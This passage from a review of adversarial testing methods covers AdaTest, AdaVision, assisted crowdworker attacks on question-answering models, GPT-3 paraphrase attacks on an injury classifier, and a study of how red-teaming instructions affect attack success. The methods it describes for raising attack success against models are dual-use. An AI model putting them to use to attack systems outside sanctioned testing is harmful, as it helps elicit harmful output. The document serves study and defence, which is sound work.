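A person can also guide the search while a language model writes the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a system in which a large language model proposes test inputs for the target. The user decides whether each result is an error and sorts the tests into topics, and this feedback steers the language model towards better tests. Once the user has found enough bugs, somebody fixes the target, for example by training it further, and the testing starts again.

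Ribeiro and Lundberg tested AdaTest with experts and non-experts on eight tasks, and report that it made users 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs than existing approaches. This gain can't be compared directly with the much smaller one from the injury tool, because AdaTest users could look for any bug they liked, while the injury contractors had to find one rare kind of failure. The comparison with existing approaches also doesn't show how many bugs the language model would have found without a person steering it.

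*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, a later version of AdaTest that gives the user more help organising the search. It adds a folder tree of topics, a separate area for topic suggestions and a "Not sure" button for results that the user can't judge. In the paper's example, a user tests a sentiment classifier on sentences about jobs. Under "Sanitation work", the classifier has failed four of six tests by treating a plain mention of such a job as negative.

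Six tests are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest the hypothesis that the classifier confuses the status of a job with the writer's opinion. The user can test this by asking for sentences about other low-status jobs. A search algorithm such as TextFooler would instead return a list of unrelated flips. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, credits AdaTest++ with making good use of two human strengths, organising observations into categories and testing hypotheses.

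The "Not sure" button matters because the user alone decides what counts as a bug. Without it, users would have to label a doubtful result a failure or a success. If they chose failure, a language model that looks for more tests like the failures could produce many doubtful tests. Steering the model this way could also amplify people's habit of reusing a tactic that has worked once.

The same division of work suits images even better, since a person can describe a photograph but can't easily make one. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces a counterpart for images called AdaVision. The user describes a group of images in words, and the system retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a very large collection from the web. The user then labels some of the results to find whole groups on which a vision model fails, such as rare objects or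 unusual scenes. AdaVision retrieves existing images instead of altering them, so no edit can change the correct label, but it also can't find the failures that pixel attacks exploit.

### Suggesting questions to crowdworkers

The most detailed evidence on assisted attacks comes from reading comprehension. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to 20 conditions and collected 2,000 validated questions in each. Some workers wrote questions alone, while others could ask a language model for a question and then accept, edit or reject it. Three other people checked each question, and workers trying to fool the target model earned a bonus for each verified error.

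The researchers varied how the assistant had learned to write questions and how it chose which ones to suggest. These are some of the results for workers who were trying to fool the target, with an assistant trained on human-written attacks:

| Help given | Verified error rate | Minutes per verified error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86% | 81 |
| The questions the assistant rated most likely | 3.09% | 41 |
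| Questions that the target answered badly | 6.30% | 21 |
| Questions that the target answered badly, with suggested answers | 9.46% | 11 |

Machine help raised the target model's error rate at most fivefold, and even then the model answered more than nine in ten questions correctly. The target was the strongest model on the Dynabench leaderboard at the time.

Another part of the experiment separates the effect of the suggestions from the effect of trying to fool a model. Here the assistant had learned only from ordinary questions:

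| | No suggestions | Suggestions that the target answered badly |
|---|---|---|
| Workers writing ordinary questions | 0.63% | 4.02% |
| Workers trying to fool the target | 1.86% | 4.66% |

People who received suggestions chosen for their difficulty, but were not trying to fool a model, produced more than twice as many model errors as people who were trying to fool one without help. Giving workers with those suggestions a model to fool raised the error rate by only 0.64 percentage points, which could be chance with samples of this size.

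This seems to be due more to how the program selects questions than to how it writes them. When it offered the questions it rated most likely, the error rate for workers writing ordinary questions was 0.62%, the same as with no suggestions. The gain came from testing questions on the target in advance and offering the ones the target got wrong, which is a simple form of automated search.

Bartolo and colleagues did not submit the assistant's questions to the checkers without a worker in between, so we can't tell how much the workers contributed. They may have made essential repairs if many of the questions were unanswerable or had the wrong answer attached, but they added little if most were fine. Workers must also have written some questions without help, since they asked for an average of less than one suggestion per question.

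### Faster, but perhaps narrower

Bartolo and colleagues also trained models on the questions from each condition and tested them on the human-written attacks from *Beat the AI* and on a group of other question-answering datasets. Scores measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. This table compares the unaided attackers with the two assisted conditions that had the best score on attacks on RoBERTa and the highest error rate:

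| Training questions | Attacks on RoBERTa | Attacks on BERT | Attacks on BiDAF | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 26.9 | 34.2 | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| Assisted, best score on attacks on RoBERTa | 30.7 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Assisted, highest verified error rate (9.53%) | 29.3 | 35.5 | 48.4 | 55.5 |

Models trained on the assisted questions generally did better against the hardest attacks. Of the 12 conditions whose assistant had learned from human-written attacks, 11 scored higher than the unaided condition on the RoBERTa set. But on the attacks on BiDAF, the weakest of the three targets, and on the other datasets, all 15 assisted conditions scored lower than the unaided one. Bartolo and colleagues describe these results as comparable, and each gap is small. It would still be surprising if all 15 scored lower by chance, unless the unaided condition happened to score unusually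 well.

One explanation is that an assistant pulls many writers towards the same kinds of question. A model trained on those questions would do well on similar ones and slightly worse on others. The training scores fit this explanation, but they don't directly measure how varied the questions are.

The condition with the highest error rate also did not produce the training data that improved models most. A team trying to expose as many errors as possible in one model may therefore prefer a different assistant from a team collecting training data.

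### When a language model attacks alone

If most of the benefit comes from generating questions and keeping the ones that fool the target, a language model could do the whole job. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) tried this for training data, using model-written questions. The target in the crowdworker experiment had trained on such questions, and unaided people fooled it only 1.86% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a RoBERTa model in the earlier project. Bartolo and colleagues think the drop came mainly from a more robust network and stricter checking rather than from the machine-written questions.

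They also argue that fully synthetic questions are bound to be less varied, because no person contributes anything new, and that questions written against one target may not fool another. This is a plausible inference from how the method works, but it is not a measured result. It applies less to a language model with broad knowledge than to a small generator trained on one collection of questions.

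The injury project offers a rare comparison of human-written and machine-written attacks on the same classifier. The researchers had GPT-3 paraphrase the contractors' passages and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless. Contractors then found an injury in 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 46% of the passages written by people. If GPT-3 worked from the whole human-written collection, paraphrasing and filtering cut the share of passages with an injury by more than half.

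Part of that loss comes from the filter, which favours false failures for the same reason as AdvGLUE's. A good classifier correctly accepts a paraphrase that has dropped the injury, but this counts as a failure because the paraphrase keeps its original label. Search algorithms' outputs also keep their original labels, so they can produce the same error.

The paraphrases resemble human attacks in subject matter because each one began as something a contractor had written. GPT-3 could vary the wording but was never asked for a new kind of injury, so the project can't show which topics a language model would choose by itself.

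The researchers also tried and failed to train a language model as an adversary. They point out that no program could check whether a passage really contained an injury, so the adversary had no reliable signal to learn from. The models of the time may have been part of the problem, since later researchers trained a language model to fool a sentiment classifier.

Current language models write much better than GPT-3, so GPT-3's 21% is a poor guide to how many of their attacks would be valid. A useful test would give a current model, a group of people and a search algorithm the same classifier and the same number of attempts, and have independent readers label every attempt before any filtering. Researchers could then compare how many distinct weaknesses each one found, as well as how many errors.

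### The instructions are part of the attack

Even when a language model attacks on its own, it follows instructions that a person wrote. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the instructions used in 228 red-teaming projects, in which people or programs try to make a generative AI system produce harmful output. Of these projects, 38 used human attackers and 190 used automated ones.

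People and programs typically receive different kinds of instruction. Instructions for people usually open with the objective, may suggest topics and strategies, and often list what participants must not do. Instructions for language models usually open by assigning a role and a goal, and specify the format of inputs and outputs. Even among exercises that test for the same harm, instructions range from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some never define what counts as harmful.

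Differences in instructions complicate any comparison between human and automated attackers. If people receive a list of forbidden tactics and a language model receives worked examples, their results may differ for that reason. The same problem affects human attacks on text models, since *Beat the AI* encouraged its workers to ask hard questions.

To measure the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions written for human red teams and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One model then followed each of the 45 versions to attack five target models, and another judged whether each response was harmful. The experiment produced 20,812 usable results.

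| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm described broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four features had a statistically significant effect, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The researchers varied the level of detail in the instructions themselves, so that comparison is experimental. Its average combines opposite patterns. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm (22.7%), while the broadest worked best for physical harm and harm to people's autonomy.

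The figures for examples and definitions are much less reliable. Each adapted version had examples only if its original did, so the comparison rests on the five original texts, however many attacks the model generated from them. If the texts with examples were better in some other way, that would look like an effect of the examples. The pattern for length is also unstable. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the researchers adjusted for the other features and for differences between targets, harms and templates.

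Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then as a target, and found the same main patterns. But none of the attackers were people, so the study doesn't show that examples or definitions would affect a human red team in the same way. The targets were also generative systems, where success depends on a judge's score instead of a wrong label.

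Even so, it gives researchers a reason to publish their instructions along with their success rates. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, not much less than a typical difference between target models (1.31). Two teams testing the same model could reach different conclusions because they told their attackers to look for different things.

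### What practitioners use

Good results in experiments don't guarantee that practitioners will use these tools. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with such testing. Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poor performers or a bad fit for their needs.

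These interviews recorded opinions about tools and did not measure how well the tools worked. The sample was small, and more than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Several were university researchers, whose needs may differ from those of a company testing its own product. The interviewees also worked on generative systems, so their complaints may not apply to tools for attacking a sentiment classifier.

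One complaint that does fit the evidence from classifiers came from a red teamer at a social media company, who said that automated tools could not judge some content accurately, so a person still had to review it. The difficulty is in deciding whether an attack has succeeded, which was also a weakness of word-substitution attacks and GPT-3's paraphrases.

Another participant used a language model in a way that avoided this problem. His team needed a large amount of realistic false information for its tests but had few good examples, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one into several versions. People still chose the material and the target. The rest of the team adopted the method.

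A drawback of leaving the judging to people is that they have to read any harmful material the machine writes. Ren and colleagues found that most of the companies involved offered no formal psychological support for this work. Feffer and colleagues automated both the attacks and the scoring, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

Some participants wanted tools that would adapt to different fields. One researcher thought experts in each field would first need to write example attacks and principles, which developers could then use to train the tools.
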